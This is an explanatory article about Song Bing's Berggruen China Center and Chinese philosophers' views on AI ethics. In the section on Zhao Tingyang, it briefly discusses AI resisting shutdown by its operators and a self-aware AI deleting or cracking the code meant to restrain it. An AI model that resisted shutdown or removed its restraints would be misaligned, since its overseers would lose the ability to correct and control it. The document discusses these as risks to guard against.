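# Song Bing on Chinese philosophy and AI ethics

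## Who is Song Bing, and how did she bring philosophers and AI scientists together?

Song Bing (宋冰), who publishes in English as Bing Song, directs the China Center of the Berggruen Institute, a think tank based in Los Angeles. She is a former capital markets lawyer and Goldman Sachs executive. She argues that AI unsettles basic assumptions about what a human being is, and that Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism should help shape how people understand and govern AI.

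Song set out the first half of that claim in a Tokyo lecture on 30 May 2025. In the abstract, published in the University of Tokyo's *第7回 学術フロンティア講義*, she describes disruptive technologies as "philosophical and intellectual events". She says that printing and the internet changed how people thought about themselves, knowledge and truth, as well as how they worked, and that AI reopens equally large questions about where the natural ends and the artificial begins, what humans have beyond intelligence, and whether machines will replace us. Her center aims to address these questions by drawing on East Asian philosophies, folk religions and social practices. This aim is much broader than drafting rules for engineers, and the center has pursued it mostly through workshops, lectures and books.

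### From law to philosophy

Song began as a researcher in administrative law, competition law and comparative procedural law. She then practised for many years as a capital markets lawyer and spent more than a decade at Goldman Sachs in China, where she rose to General Counsel and General Manager of the China business, according to Caixin's *Song Bing* profile. The South China Morning Post's *Song Bing* page adds that she ran Goldman Sachs Gao Hua, the bank's joint-venture securities company in Beijing. Caixin also lists her as a board member of Goldman Sachs (China), a role she held after leaving the bank.

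Song briefly explains her career change in *Bing Song*, a profile from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. She cites an interest in "big issues" and says she no longer wanted a "normal" professional life in law or banking. She also says that existential risks, meaning dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, have galvanized the whole world, and that this gives her hope.

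Song's current title is uncertain because the Berggruen Institute's own pages conflict. In May 2026, its *Bing Song* page listed her as Senior Vice President and director of the China Center. Its *co-becoming* page lists her as the Institute's President, as does the publisher's description of a book she co-edited in 2026. But in March 2026, the Institute's *Dawn Nakagawa* page listed Nakagawa as President. Song may have taken over during the year, or someone may have used the title loosely.

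### The three traditions

Confucianism began with Confucius, a teacher who lived around 500 BCE, and later thinkers such as Mencius and Xunzi developed it. It is mainly about how people become good through relationships, first in the family and then in the wider society, and through ritual propriety (*li*), the conduct that fits each relationship. Mencius thought people are born with moral inclinations, while Xunzi thought human nature is bad and must be deliberately reshaped.

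Daoism is named after the *dao*, or "way", the order or source that heaven, earth and humans follow. Its two best-known classics, the *Daodejing* and the *Zhuangzi*, date largely from the fourth and third centuries BCE and recommend acting in accord with the way, with as little forcing and contrivance as possible. A religion with its own priests, rites and deities developed later.

Buddhism began in India and reached China about two thousand years ago. It teaches that everything, including the self, arises from conditions and passes away, and that people suffer because they cling to things as if they would last. Buddhists practice to loosen that clinging and cultivate compassion for all beings that can feel.

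All three traditions teach that social good starts with self-cultivation, which means lifelong work on one's own character. Confucians and Daoists also drew on an older text, the Book of Changes (*Yijing*), which treats constant change as the basic nature of reality.

The connection to machines is clearer in a July 2020 lecture by Roger Ames, a philosopher at Peking University, translator of the Confucian *Analects* and academic director of Song's center. The Berggruen Institute's *Confucian Commonsense Meets the AI Revolution* (2020) recounts that Ames read from the Book of Changes the story of the legendary rulers who gave people their first tools. Fu Xi knotted cords into nets, Shen Nong shaped wood into farm implements and opened markets, and their successors hollowed out boats, yoked oxen and built gates. Society accepted each invention because it benefited the world, and Ames saw no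 reason in principle why robots should be different.

Ames then gave the Daoist reply, a story in which Zigong, a disciple of Confucius, meets an old farmer carrying water to his field in pails. Zigong recommends a well-sweep, a pivoting pole that lifts water with far less effort. The farmer gets angry, because his teacher had warned him that people who use contrived devices end up with contriving minds. Ames took the warning seriously, and named atomic bombs and technologies that poison the water as inventions that fail the test of benefiting the world. He also worried about his own tradition, because family reverence and harmony can become blind obedience.

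Commenting on the lecture, Song traced the worry about "the morality of machines" to a fear that machines will conquer humans, which leads people to insist on ranking above them. She argued that in a world without a hierarchy of humans, objects and nature, there is no distinction between artificial and human beings. This is the Institute's paraphrase, and she may have put it more carefully. As paraphrased, the conclusion does not follow, because two beings can belong to one moral order, with neither ranked above the other, and still differ in whether they can suffer or be held responsible. Ames himself asked that technology serve humanity and the world, which seems to preserve some distinction between humans and machines.

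### The Institute and its Beijing center

The investor Nicolas Berggruen and the writer Nathan Gardels founded the Berggruen Institute in 2010, after conversations in California about the financial crisis, failing political institutions and the rise of China. The Institute's *An institute exploring the ideas we need for our changing world* describes a network with centers in Los Angeles, Beijing and Venice, a magazine called *Noema* and an annual philosophy prize of $1 million. Berggruen's fortune funds most of this, and in 2016 the Institute announced a $500 million endowment from the Nicolas Berggruen Charitable Trust.

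Song was directing the Institute's work in China by 2017, before it had a permanent home there. In June 2018 the Institute committed $25.5 million to a research center on Peking University's campus, with Song and a representative of the university as co-directors, according to the Peking University Education Foundation (USA)'s *Berggruen Institute and Peking University Announce New Hub for Research & Dialogue* (2018). She said she hoped to build a platform where leading thinkers "from East and West" could debate. The center opened that December and funds both fellowships and meetings.

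### The dialogues

At an early meeting, on 27 December 2017, the roboticist Chen Xiaoping gave the main lecture, on the scientific and human challenges of AI. Chen, of the University of Science and Technology of China, had built a humanoid robot called Jia Jia and wanted to bring robots into Chinese households. Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, responded by asking AI researchers whether people need AI to work for them or to think for them.

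Zhao accepted that AI might one day supply the welfare people need, but thought it could also make them lose their relationships with one another. He considered AI most dangerous as a weapon. The Berggruen Institute's *Peking University and the China Center Workshop* reports that he proposed a worldwide agreement backed by a "Tianxia system", his modern version of the old Chinese idea of "all under heaven". Under this system, a global power would restrain high-risk actions.

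More than 40 people attended, including entrepreneurs, investors and an adviser to the research institute of the internet company Tencent. The discussion was mainly among scholars at Chinese institutions, including the Canadian political theorist Daniel Bell, who held posts at two Chinese universities. Peter Hershock, of the East-West Center in Hawaii, was one of the few exceptions. The Institute, which hosted the event, called such exchanges between scientists and philosophers rare in China, a plausible claim for 2017.

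The next meeting, on 17 and 18 March 2018, was plainly a Chinese–Western dialogue. Ames opened it by describing the Institute's wish to carry Chinese voices to Western thinkers and policy makers, and the participants came from Cambridge, Stanford, Wesleyan and Hawaii as well as the main Chinese universities. The Berggruen Institute's *Frontiers and Futures of AI and Robotics* gives a good idea of what the scientists brought:

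- Chen argued that AlphaGo, the Go-playing program that had beaten the best human players, contained no new cutting-edge technique. Its makers had combined existing techniques on a large scale and tested them, and had given up the older ideal of an exact analytic model.
- Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, described an attempt at a road map to machine consciousness. His team had put robots through a version of the mirror test, which checks whether an animal recognises its own reflection. He also asked what attitude people would need in order to live alongside intelligent agents.
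- Luo Dingsheng, of Peking University, spoke about nursing robots for the old. He wanted them to leak as little private information as possible, to suit people who find new devices hard, and to respect what the patient wants.

Luo, an engineer, added that such robots should strengthen, not weaken, the sense of responsibility that grown children feel towards their parents. This design requirement is close to the Confucian virtue of filial piety, and it shows directly how an old value might change a machine. Two other requests are harder to turn into a design. Hershock, from the philosophers' side, asked for AI to be considered as a web of relationships between people and machines, and Tang Yiyuan, then a fellow at Stanford, asked for a balance of Eastern wisdom with Western technology and philosophy.

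The workshop that gave the project its name, "When AI Meets Chinese Philosophers", took place in late March, in what must have been 2019. The Berggruen Institute's *When AI Meets Chinese Philosophers* gives no year, but the Peking University center that hosted the workshop opened in December 2018, and the organisers were still planning the book that came out in February 2020. The sixteen speakers included Chinese AI specialists and scholars of the humanities and social sciences from several countries. The subject was Chinese thought: the Book of Changes, the three traditions, and two other ancient schools, Mohism and Legalism.

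The philosophers asked about the foundations of the AI revolution, and the scientists gave technical answers. The scientists thought digital ethics was the most urgent task. Judging by the systems of 2019, the group thought AI could not threaten human existence for the time being, and worried more about biased algorithms, cyberattacks and great powers dominating the field. The Institute's account does not name who held these views, so readers cannot tell who disagreed with whom or whether anyone changed their mind.

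The main product was *Intelligence and Wisdom: Artificial Intelligence Meets Chinese Philosophers*, an essay collection that Song edited. CITIC Press published the Chinese edition in 2020, and Springer published the English edition in 2021.

### The Hangzhou forum and the question of policy

On 6 June 2021, Song's center and the AI ethics committee of the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence, a professional society, held a forum in Hangzhou and online. It was the third in an annual series. The year is again inferred from what the speakers discussed: research published in 2020, Google's dismissal of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru that December, and a recent dispute over Tesla's data.

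The first panel dealt with practical matters. Yao Xin, a computer scientist, counted 101 sets of AI guidelines issued around the world between 2010 and 2020. Of these, 86 listed transparency as a keyword and 82 listed justice and fairness. He asked how anyone could make machine learning fair when the measures of fairness conflict with each other and with accuracy. Xu Ke, a legal scholar, described the protections in China's Personal Information Protection Law against profiling, personalised recommendations and automated decisions. Chen thought that adding ethical constraints to commercial innovation would fix simple problems such as data security, but not deeper ones. Care for the elderly, for example, may never be profitable enough for the market to supply.

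The second panel was more philosophical, though it drew less on Chinese thought than one might expect. In the Berggruen Institute's *Ethics in Digital Governance*, only Zhu Jing of Xiamen University draws on the classical debate about human nature. Duan Weiwen, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, used Michel Foucault, Gilles Deleuze and Shoshana Zuboff to describe how people live under "the gaze of data". Tobias Rees, who ran another Institute program, argued that machine learning breaks the exclusive link between humans and intelligence, a link he dated to seventeenth-century Europe. Hershock distinguished tools, which a person can decline to use, from technologies, which surround everyone. For example, a person can refuse to own a gun but cannot leave a society that guns have changed. Most of the speakers worked in China and a few came from North America, but much of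 the theory was Western regardless of the speaker.

Of all these events, the forum was the closest to law and industry, and so the most likely to have affected policy. The Institute's accounts record no policy effect from it or the other events. The Institute does have access to Chinese leaders, and it counts exchanges between President Xi Jinping and its 21st Century Council, a group of former heads of government and technology executives, among its achievements. But it does not connect Song's dialogues with those exchanges, which are a separate activity.

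### Co-becoming, and the work since 2025

In August 2021 Song's center turned to *gongsheng* (共生), or co-becoming, the idea that beings exist and develop through one another. The Chinese word also translates "symbiosis" in biology, and the first workshop brought together the life sciences and Chinese philosophy. A second workshop, in October 2021, covered what the concept means in different cultures. For a third, in September 2022, the center added sociologists, anthropologists, ecologists and scholars of international relations, who discussed whether the idea could support an order that spans peoples and species. *《跨越语境的共生》出版*, the Berggruen Institute's notice of the resulting book, gives these dates but does not make clear how many participants came from outside China.

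Palgrave Macmillan published that book, *Gongsheng Across Contexts*, in January 2024. Song edited it with the philosopher Yiwen Zhan, and it is free to read online. A fourth workshop, in Tokyo that March, included scholars from China, Japan, South Korea, France and Germany. A second volume, Song and McConaghy's *Co-Becoming*, has a publication date of 9 September 2026. Five years after the project began, the book's publisher still describes co-becoming as "a relatively unfamiliar concept in global intellectual discourse".

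AI has remained part of the program. In *Berggruen Institute China 2025 Annual Report*, Song and Liu (2025) list new projects on the metaphysics of AI, consciousness across cultures, and ideas of immortality in the age of AI. They also report an essay competition on consciousness and a move in March 2025 to a permanent house on the Peking University campus.

For 2026–27 the Berggruen Institute chose six fellows for the center from 200 applicants, and the group mixes disciplines as the early workshops did. Luo Huan, a neuroscientist, will look for a biologically grounded way to assess whether a machine is conscious. Fu Xinyi, a scholar of Buddhism, will ask what a theory of AI could draw from the doctrine of Consciousness-Only, which holds that the world people experience is a product of mind. Cao Jianfeng, who spoke in Hangzhou as a Tencent researcher, works on AI safety and governance. Zhan,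 Song's co-editor, plans, among other things, to find out how philosophers could be useful to the AI industry.

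## What do the philosophers in "Intelligence and Wisdom" say about AI?

The Chinese and English editions of *Intelligence and Wisdom* leave different impressions because their contributors differ. The Chinese edition has essays by 17 contributors, all listed in the Berggruen Institute's press release *Intelligence and Wisdom*. The English edition has an introduction by Song and nine chapters, according to *New Book*, a post on the Chinese philosophy blog Warp, Weft, and Way. Eight authors appear in both, and Roger Ames joined for the English edition. The nine missing from the English edition include the political theorist Daniel Bell; Yao Zhongqiu, who had written about AI as a companion to humans; and the scientists Chen Xiaoping and Zeng Yi, with whom the philosophers had been discussing AI.

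The publisher's summary of Song's *Intelligence and Wisdom* (2021) credits "nine leading Chinese philosophers", using "Chinese" loosely. Stephen Angle is an American who teaches at Wesleyan University in Connecticut. Robin Wang works at Loyola Marymount University in Los Angeles, Li Chenyang made much of his career in Singapore, and Ames came to Peking University from North America. The book is better evidence of what specialists can do with Chinese thought than of what people in China think about AI. According to a bookseller's page, only half of the book is open access: the introduction and the chapters by Li, Wang, Liu Fenghe and Zhao Tingyang.

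### Confucians on family, human nature and virtue

Gan Chunsong (2021), a philosopher at Peking University, begins *Artificial Intelligence, Emotion, and Order* by observing that great inventions have opened new epochs and changed how people produce things, which has prompted further inventions. The Confucian worry about AI, the latest of these inventions, concerns the family. Confucians think people learn to be good at home, where affection comes first and duty grows out of it. By looking after ageing parents, children learn to care for others, including neighbours and strangers. If machines take over the nursing and companionship, people lose that practice. The Berggruen Institute reports that Song thought the Confucian scholars were the most alarmed of her contributors for this reason.

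The chores and the affection may not go together, although the worry assumes they do. A robot that lifts and washes an old man could leave his tired daughter with more patience for talking to him. The engineer Luo Dingsheng hoped for something like this when he described his nursing robots in 2018. Reading the classics cannot settle whether it will happen.

Li Chenyang is much less alarmed, because he doubts that humans have an essence for AI to threaten. He goes through the things that once made people feel special. Copernicus moved the earth from the centre of the universe, Darwin gave humans animal ancestors, and Freud made reason a small part of the mind. Intelligence was the last of these, and machines now have it. Li raises similar objections to Confucian accounts of what makes humans unique. Mencius said that only humans have a heart that cannot bear the suffering of others, but engineers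 can program a robot to stop when it detects suffering. Xunzi said that only humans form communities, but military robots can coordinate on a battlefield.

Li concludes that people lose nothing essential if they merge with their machines. He retells the story of Zigong and the old farmer who refuses a labour-saving device. Ames took the story as a warning, but Li sides against the farmer. He argues that the refusal makes sense only if a simple life is what makes us human, and he sees no reason to believe that.

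Li moves too quickly from behaviour to character. In Mencius's example, a person who sees a child about to fall into a well feels alarm at once, with no thought of reward or reputation. The feeling matters more than the action, and a robot that halts on a signal may have none. Li has since moved towards this objection. In *A Fundamental Difference between Virtuous Humans and Virtuous Robotic AI Systems* (2025), Li accepts that robots can exhibit virtue but argues that they remain fundamentally different from virtuous people.

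Li also finds two models for making AI moral in the Confucian tradition. Mencius's model would give a machine something like a kind heart, with an overriding aversion to doing harm, which would suit medical and care robots. Xunzi's would give each machine rules for its task, much as driverless cars follow traffic law. Li combines the two by requiring that the machine first benefit humanity and that its rules serve that aim. He bases how people should treat the machine on the Confucian idea of graded love, in which people owe affection to their parents, care to other people, and a thrifty respect to things. A capable machine could come to deserve more than a thing does without becoming anyone's equal. Li contrasts this with Kantian ethics, which he thinks would have to either include the machine fully in the moral community or exclude it.

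A dispute outside the book shows how hard it is to turn Confucian virtues into rules. *中国国内のAI倫理研究の現状について* (侯, 2022), a Japanese-language survey of Chinese research, describes the philosopher JeeLoo Liu's proposal that robots follow three ranked rules: do the assigned job, avoid doing what people would most dislike, and help people to improve morally. Under these rules, a driverless car must not swerve into a tree and kill its passengers, even to save a school bus, because its job is to protect the passengers. Wu Tongli replied that virtues such as loyalty and humaneness depend on the situation, and that a rulebook removes this dependence. Fang Xudong objected that a robot which puts its job first would be morally indifferent, in a tradition that admires whoever runs to save a child from falling into a well. Li avoids Fang's objection by ranking human benefit above the rules, but he doesn't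 say whose benefit should count when people's interests conflict.

Angle asks whether AI can lead the people who use it to genuine virtue. Confucians have long distinguished virtue from correct behaviour. In the *Analects*, Confucius says that people governed by punishments will stay out of trouble but feel no shame, while people led by virtue and ritual will correct themselves. If an app's constant reminders get a man to visit his mother every Sunday, he is no better a son unless he comes to want to go and would still go without them. But ritual also begins as outward practice, and a child who has to bow may come to feel respect. It is hard to know whether a machine's prompts would work in the same way or just make people depend on them.

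### Daoists on flow and the altered body

In *Can a Machine Flow Like Dao?*, Robin Wang (2021) treats AI as already part of daily life, so her title question is about the present. The best-known example of such flow is a butcher in the *Zhuangzi* whose knife never gets blunt because he has stopped forcing it and lets it pass through the gaps between the joints. Judged from outside, a machine trained on millions of examples might do as well. But the butcher has also stopped straining for a result, while engineers train a machine towards a target.

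Wang returned to the subject in April 2026 with *The Bright Machine and the Dim Human*, which starts from a line in the *Daodejing*, "The bright Dao appears dim". Wang takes the line to mean that the deepest things do not appear brilliant. If so, a dazzling answer from a machine is no sign of depth. This caution is useful but hard to apply as a test, since nobody can see from outside whether a smooth performance, by a machine or a person, comes from flow or from calculation.

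Gai Fei writes about Daoism as a religion whose followers have long tried to escape death by changing the body. Big Think (2025), in an excerpt from a book on AI in China, summarises Gai's account of alchemists who used minerals in the hope of gaining an immortal, metallic body. Given that history, Daoists need not see a metal body as an insult to human nature. The history is also a warning, since elixirs made with mercury and lead poisoned many of the people who took them, and later Daoists relied more on breathing and meditation. The alchemists also wanted to go on living as themselves, and a machine that copied someone's mind might not extend that person's life.

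### A Buddhist on suffering

Liu Fenghe is more interested in the people who worry about AI than in AI itself. Liu holds that everything, from humans to minerals and machines, expresses one unchanging Being, as a mirror stays the same while images come and go in it. People suffer because they mistake the images for reality and their bodies for themselves. Technology cannot correct this mistake, and making the body immortal would only prolong it. A wise person therefore neither promotes nor rejects AI, and uses whatever is at hand to help others wake up.

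Liu also argues that machines can never be conscious, because consciousness comes from Being and cannot create itself, and machines are designed by human consciousness. This does not follow, since parents do not know how to create consciousness either, yet their children have it. If even minerals express Being, Liu needs a reason why Being could not express itself as awareness in a computer. An unchanging Being is also hard to reconcile with the Buddhist teaching that everything arises from conditions, although some Chinese schools speak of an original nature to which people can awaken.

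Liu believes the enlightened would stay calm even if AI harmed humanity, because nothing can destroy Being. This view may console readers, but it doesn't give regulators any action to take.

### Ames and Zhang on what a human being is

In the chapter *‘Zoetology’*, Ames contrasts the Book of Changes with the Greek idea of substance, in which each kind of thing has a permanent essence that fixes its purpose and excludes everything else. In a world made of change and relationships, no such essence separates people from machines. Ames thus comes close to Li's conclusion through a different argument.

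Zhang Xianglong combines phenomenology, the study of lived experience, with an East Asian philosophy of mind to examine time-consciousness. Someone listening to a melody is still aware of the notes that have just passed and already expects the next ones. Without this, they would hear only separate sounds. If human nature depends on this kind of experience, a machine could pass every test of intelligence and still lack it.

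### Zhao Tingyang's case against self-aware AI

Zhao is the most alarmed of the contributors to the English edition. He published an earlier version of his argument in 2018. Ding's *The Bostrom of China?* introduced it to English readers by comparing Zhao to Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* made the subject widely known.

Zhao thinks the danger of AI begins when a machine becomes aware of itself and has a will of its own. A program that beats everyone at Go or a robot doctor is harmless in his view, because machines are meant to outperform people. He argues that self-awareness and will make humans the most dangerous creatures on earth, and that a more powerful being with the same traits would be worse. It could rewrite its own rules to suit its interests. Even if it were kind, people would live as its dependants, no longer in charge of their own existence.

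Much of this assumes that people can control any machine that lacks self-awareness, which is doubtful. Even a program with no inner life might resist its operators if a shutdown would keep it from reaching a badly chosen goal. Western writers on existential risk from AI have worried about this for years. If they are right, engineers could avoid building conscious machines and still lose control of the ones they build.

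Zhao doubts that a machine will become self-aware on its own. Fish and reptiles became very well adapted without turning into a higher kind of being, and he expects the same of computers that merely get better at what they do. A Turing machine, the mathematical model of an ordinary computer, follows preset rules. He says it would calculate forever if asked for the last digit of pi, while a person would see that the question is hopeless and drop it. In his view, mathematics became self-reflective only when the logician Kurt Gödel constructed a statement that refers to its own unprovability. Zhao infers that machines would become self-aware only if scientists built self-awareness into them.

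These examples are no longer convincing. Today's chatbots can explain that pi has no last digit, even though they are still programs running on ordinary computers. Gödel showed that arithmetic could already express statements about itself, which is close to the opposite of what Zhao needs, and programmers have long written code that inspects and changes itself. None of this makes a machine conscious, but it removes his main reason for thinking that self-reflection could appear only if someone built it in.

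Zhao expects serious harm long before that point. He thinks new jobs will replace old ones, but nothing will replace the experience of working. As he warned in 2017, people may stop needing each other if machines supply every service. He defines humans by their relationships, so he sees this as a loss of humanity itself. He also expects a small elite to keep longer lives and enhanced minds for itself. People tolerate unequal wealth more readily than they would unequal lifespans, and the excluded majority might prefer to bring everyone down. Zhao thinks such a war could destroy humanity before any AI dictator could.

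Li would answer the threat by giving AI good values, but Zhao thinks that would make it more dangerous. He argues that people disagree about values, so a machine that held one set would oppose those who held another, and that a self-aware machine could delete any code that served humans at the machine's expense. He would rather AI had no desires or preferences, and compares such a mind to Buddha-nature. But a system with no preferences has no reason to do one thing rather than another. Any useful AI will need something that works like a preference, and someone will have to choose it.

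Zhao's case against endless technological progress comes from the Book of Changes and its idea of *shengsheng*, the continuing flourishing of life. Ames had used the book's stories about the inventors of nets, ploughs and boats to defend new tools. Zhao argues from the same stories that because people make things to secure a future, they must not make anything that could end it. Modern technology mostly passed this test until nuclear weapons arrived in 1945. He argues that gene editing and self-aware AI are gambles because nobody can predict the result or undo the worst one, and that no benefit justifies risking the species. The rule is persuasive for a technology that would probably destroy humanity, but much less so for one that carries a tiny risk, because giving up a technology also means giving up the lives it might have saved.

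Zhao then considers what people would need to live alongside a self-aware AI. Both sides would need almost unlimited energy, so that they would not fight over it. The machine would also need a self-destruct program that went off if it tried to alter its own code. He names this device after Gödel and admits that it is a philosopher's fantasy. Gödel's theorem is about what formal systems can prove, and it doesn't show how to write code that a clever machine cannot remove. Zhao himself adds that the machine might crack the program, or that a deranged machine might deliberately destroy itself after people had come to depend on it. He therefore concludes that the only safe course is never to build an all-powerful AI that can reflect on itself.

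Someone would have to enforce the ban. Each country and company gains by pressing ahead, even if everyone would be safer stopping, and Zhao thinks neither markets nor democratic votes can turn these separate interests into a sensible common choice. He again proposes the Tianxia system, which would make the whole world one political unit. Its members would put reducing harm to each other ahead of maximising their own gains. A change would count as an improvement only if everyone benefited, which is stricter than the economists' Pareto standard, which requires only that someone gains and nobody loses.

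But countries that cannot agree to stop an AI race would first have to agree on a world authority with the power to stop it, which is harder. Zhao does not explain how they would reach that agreement. The elite he fears would also have a strong reason to seek control of an authority that could police every laboratory.

Zhao published a book on AI in 2022. In *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence by Tingyang Zhao*, Zhou welcomes it as a fresh perspective and a demonstration of what Chinese philosophy can contribute. Zhou also highlights a further step in Zhao's argument, that a machine that invented its own universal language could use it to redefine every program, which presumably includes the ones meant to restrain it. An English version, *The Future of Bi-Subjectivities When AI Speaks Its Mind* (Zhao 2027), groups his essays into those from before ChatGPT and those from after.

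### Is there one Chinese view?

The philosophers disagree about whether machines can be self-aware and how to respond to AI. According to Li, scientists at Columbia University have already found self-awareness in some machines. Zhao thinks no machine has it yet but that scientists might one day build one that does, and Liu thinks they never can. Li expects people to merge with AI, Zhao wants to forbid the most advanced kind, and Liu thinks human ignorance is a much bigger problem than AI.

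The Chinese edition also included people who build AI, whose priorities differed from the philosophers'. According to 侯, one of them, Chen, said in 2019 that AI would not rule humanity in the near term, and that people should research the distant future rather than guess about it. He thought that holding back the industry would only delay solutions to its problems. He also reported that people who met his robot Jia Jia felt it was neither a person nor a thing.

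Chinese scholars outside the book are just as divided. Peng Guoxiang, writing as a Confucian, traces the fear of conscious AI to the belief that machines exist only to serve humans, and thinks a conscious AI could become a friend. Wang Tianen draws on Bostrom and takes the risk of extinction seriously. Du Yanyong would limit machines' intelligence.

In the Chinese edition, Song described both deep concern about lost autonomy and meaning and calmer lines of thought. The publisher's summary of the English edition gives a simpler account, and attributes the calm partly to the many Chinese philosophers who doubt that machine intelligence will exceed ours. Song also reports this doubt in *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence*. Liu shares it, but Zhao is nearly certain that machines will become far more powerful than people, and Li thinks that some have already overtaken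 us.

Most of these philosophers turn questions about machines into questions about people, such as how they treat their parents, whether they want to be good, and what they cling to. That gives some support to Song's emphasis on self-cultivation, but much less to her claim that Chinese traditions make people calmer about AI. Zhao, for example, starts from the Book of Changes and ends up arguing for a ban.

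## Do Chinese traditions explain why China fears AI less?

Zhao's alarm about superintelligence fits badly with a claim Song made in *Noema*, the Berggruen Institute's magazine. She wrote that existential risk from AI had caused much less panic in China than in the West, and she traced the difference to Confucian, Daoist and Buddhist habits of thought. She hedged the explanation with "probably" and "perhaps" and cited no surveys. She generalized about "the Chinese" mostly from the views of philosophers.

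### Song's explanation

Song starts with non-anthropocentrism. The Book of Changes describes the universe in terms of heaven, earth and man, and humans flourish only if they follow the laws of nature. Humans have a special ability to learn from nature and to help heaven and earth flourish, but should use it with respect and awe. In the *Daodejing*, Laozi says that man takes his law from the earth, the earth from heaven, and heaven from the dao. Zhuangzi says that heaven, earth and man were born together. Buddhists see humans as one of many kinds of sentient beings, all of which have Buddha-nature.

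AI cannot displace humans from the top place if they never held it. Song adds that people have always lived with beings that surpass them in some ways. Daoist teaching includes many immortals, so an AI could be one more "super-being". Some Confucian and Daoist scholars already think of AIs as possible companions or friends.

She also thinks Chinese culture accepts uncertainty more readily. The Book of Changes, Daoist advice to adapt to circumstances and the Buddhist teaching of impermanence all treat change as normal. Song quotes Richard Wilhelm, a German missionary who translated the Book of Changes: "There is no situation without a way out." This attitude might well make people calmer about losing a job or seeing an industry disappear. It offers much less comfort about extinction, since no one would be left to adapt.

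The last part of Song's explanation is self-cultivation. She says many Chinese philosophers think that humans may be "the crux of the problem", and that people cannot build moral AI unless they are ethically reflective themselves. But this shifts the worry from the machine to its makers without reducing it. Song thinks that people compete too hard and care too much about wealth, and anyone who agrees with her has good reason to fear what such people will build.

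Song's essay is less calm about AI than its main claim suggests. Besides the philosophers' worries about autonomy, meaning and the family, she reports concern about tampering with the human genome. She also says that AI is not a "natural" development, so respect for natural ways of life should guide it and sometimes "suppress" it. Belief in the unity of humans and nature can therefore also be a reason for alarm about AI.

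Many of the philosophers also doubt that machines will surpass humans. That doubt would be enough to explain their calm, even without the influence of the Book of Changes, but it has become much harder to defend. As early as July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for secondary-school students, which was enough for a gold-medal score. Even if wisdom is more than solving problems, as a philosopher could reply, a machine could be dangerous without being wise.

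### Did the traditions put humans on top?

According to Song, none of the three traditions gives humans a supreme position or sees them as competing with nature. In *Early Confucian "Human Supremacy" and Its Daoist Critique* (2023), Hans-Georg Moeller, a philosopher at the University of Macau, finds both human supremacy and competition with nature in two of the main early Confucian texts. The paper appeared in *Humanism, Post-humanism and Transhumanism in Transcultural Perspective*, a special issue of the journal *Asian Studies*.

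Xunzi ranked humans above everything else in the world. Water and fire have energy, plants also have life, animals also have awareness, and only humans also have righteousness. People are weaker than oxen and slower than horses, but they put both to work because people can cooperate. In Moeller's reading, this cooperation depends on a hierarchy that places the old over the young, men over women, and rulers over the ruled.

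Mencius made a similar case by recounting how sage rulers channelled the floods, burned the vegetation off the hills, and drove tigers, leopards, rhinoceroses and elephants into the distant wilds. They also taught people the duties that distinguish them from beasts. Moeller calls this "supremacy", not just superiority, because both texts conclude that humans ought to dominate other beings.

The Daoists fit Song's description much better. Moeller cites the same passage from the *Daodejing* that Song does, and reads many stories in the *Zhuangzi* as satire on Confucians who want to humanise everything. In one, a ruler honours a seabird as a guest, with music and fine meat, and it dies within days. In another, two emperors want to repay their host, Hundun, who has no face, so they bore seven holes in him to give him one, and he dies.

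Moeller's reading contradicts Song's on Mencius and Xunzi, but some of Song's argument still holds. She also gives humans a special role between heaven and earth, and Xunzi's humans share energy, life and awareness with the beings below them, so they are still part of nature even though they rank above the rest of it. Moeller also exempts contemporary Confucians, the kind Song invited to her workshops. Two other contributors to the special issue are closer to Song's view. Gloria Luque-Moya finds a harmonious relationship between humans and nature in early Confucianism, and Xiang Shuchen argues that Chinese metaphysics made the line between human and non-human fluid.

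The disagreement matters most for Song's claim that the three traditions "all subscribe" to non-anthropocentrism. Moeller warns against an old habit of merging the three, usually within a Confucian framework, because this hides how sharply the Daoists attacked the Confucians.

Xunzi's ranking also suggests a different reason to be calm about AI. A machine with energy and knowledge but no righteousness would rank with the ox and the horse, as something for people to use. Someone who accepts this ranking may be unafraid of AI because they place humans above it, which is the opposite of Song's explanation.

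### What early thinkers made of machines

In *Machine Decision Is Not Final*, a collection on AI in China, Greenspan, Konior and colleagues (2025) name Song and point out that early practitioners of the schools she relies on often criticized machines, as in the story of the old farmer who refuses the well-sweep. In Urbanomic's *Fleeting Forces and Clever Machinations*, they describe tales from the Warring States period (475–221 BCE) about self-driving carriages and mechanical birds that spied on enemies. These tales provoked worries about destruction beyond human control, so the fear of runaway machines is more than two thousand years old in China.

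Other Chinese thinkers welcomed technology. The Mohists sided with artisans against the Confucian ideal of transmitting tradition without adding to it. Shen Kuo, an eleventh-century scholar who recorded inventions and discoveries, saw no contradiction between Confucius and technology. Buddhists were among the first to use printing, and some now use robot monks. Europe's history is just as mixed. Many Europeans resisted Hindu-Arabic numerals, and a nineteenth-century German critic thought that even wanting to take photographs was blasphemous. Both attitudes have precedents in both places, so ancient texts are a poor guide to what people feel now.

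Song has accepted that philosophy had a limited effect on technology. The Berggruen Institute's *AI Narratives* reports a talk by a Professor Zhang, who argued that philosophers' disdain for technology did not effectively hold back its development in any dynasty. Song summed up the talk by saying that China's ancient philosophies did not seem to inhibit its technologies. This does not refute her explanation, because people can build machines they fear. But she needs to show why philosophers' ideas would greatly affect what people fear when their disapproval had so little effect on what people built.

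Greenspan and colleagues also warn that claims of a natural sympathy between AI and Chinese thought can easily serve business interests and national ambitions. Asia Times' *China's cultural advantage in the AI age* (2025), for example, argues that the most "culturally prepared" societies will be best placed to steer superintelligence, and that China's Confucian and Daoist background makes it one of them. Song does not go that far, and she criticises zero-sum competition. Her claim could still be true, but people who want China to win an AI race find it useful and so have little reason to check it.

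### What the surveys measure

People in China are unusually positive about AI. Between 20 March and 3 April 2026, Ipsos (2026), a polling company, surveyed 23,532 adults under 75 in 32 countries. It asked whether products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks, and whether they make people nervous. It also asked whether AI was likely to replace people's jobs within five years and whether it would improve their country's economy. These are the percentages who said yes:

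| Country | More benefits than drawbacks | Makes me nervous | Likely to replace my job | Will improve the economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 85 | 40 | 52 | 77 |
| India | 80 | 63 | 58 | 65 |
| Singapore | 68 | 58 | 45 | 39 |
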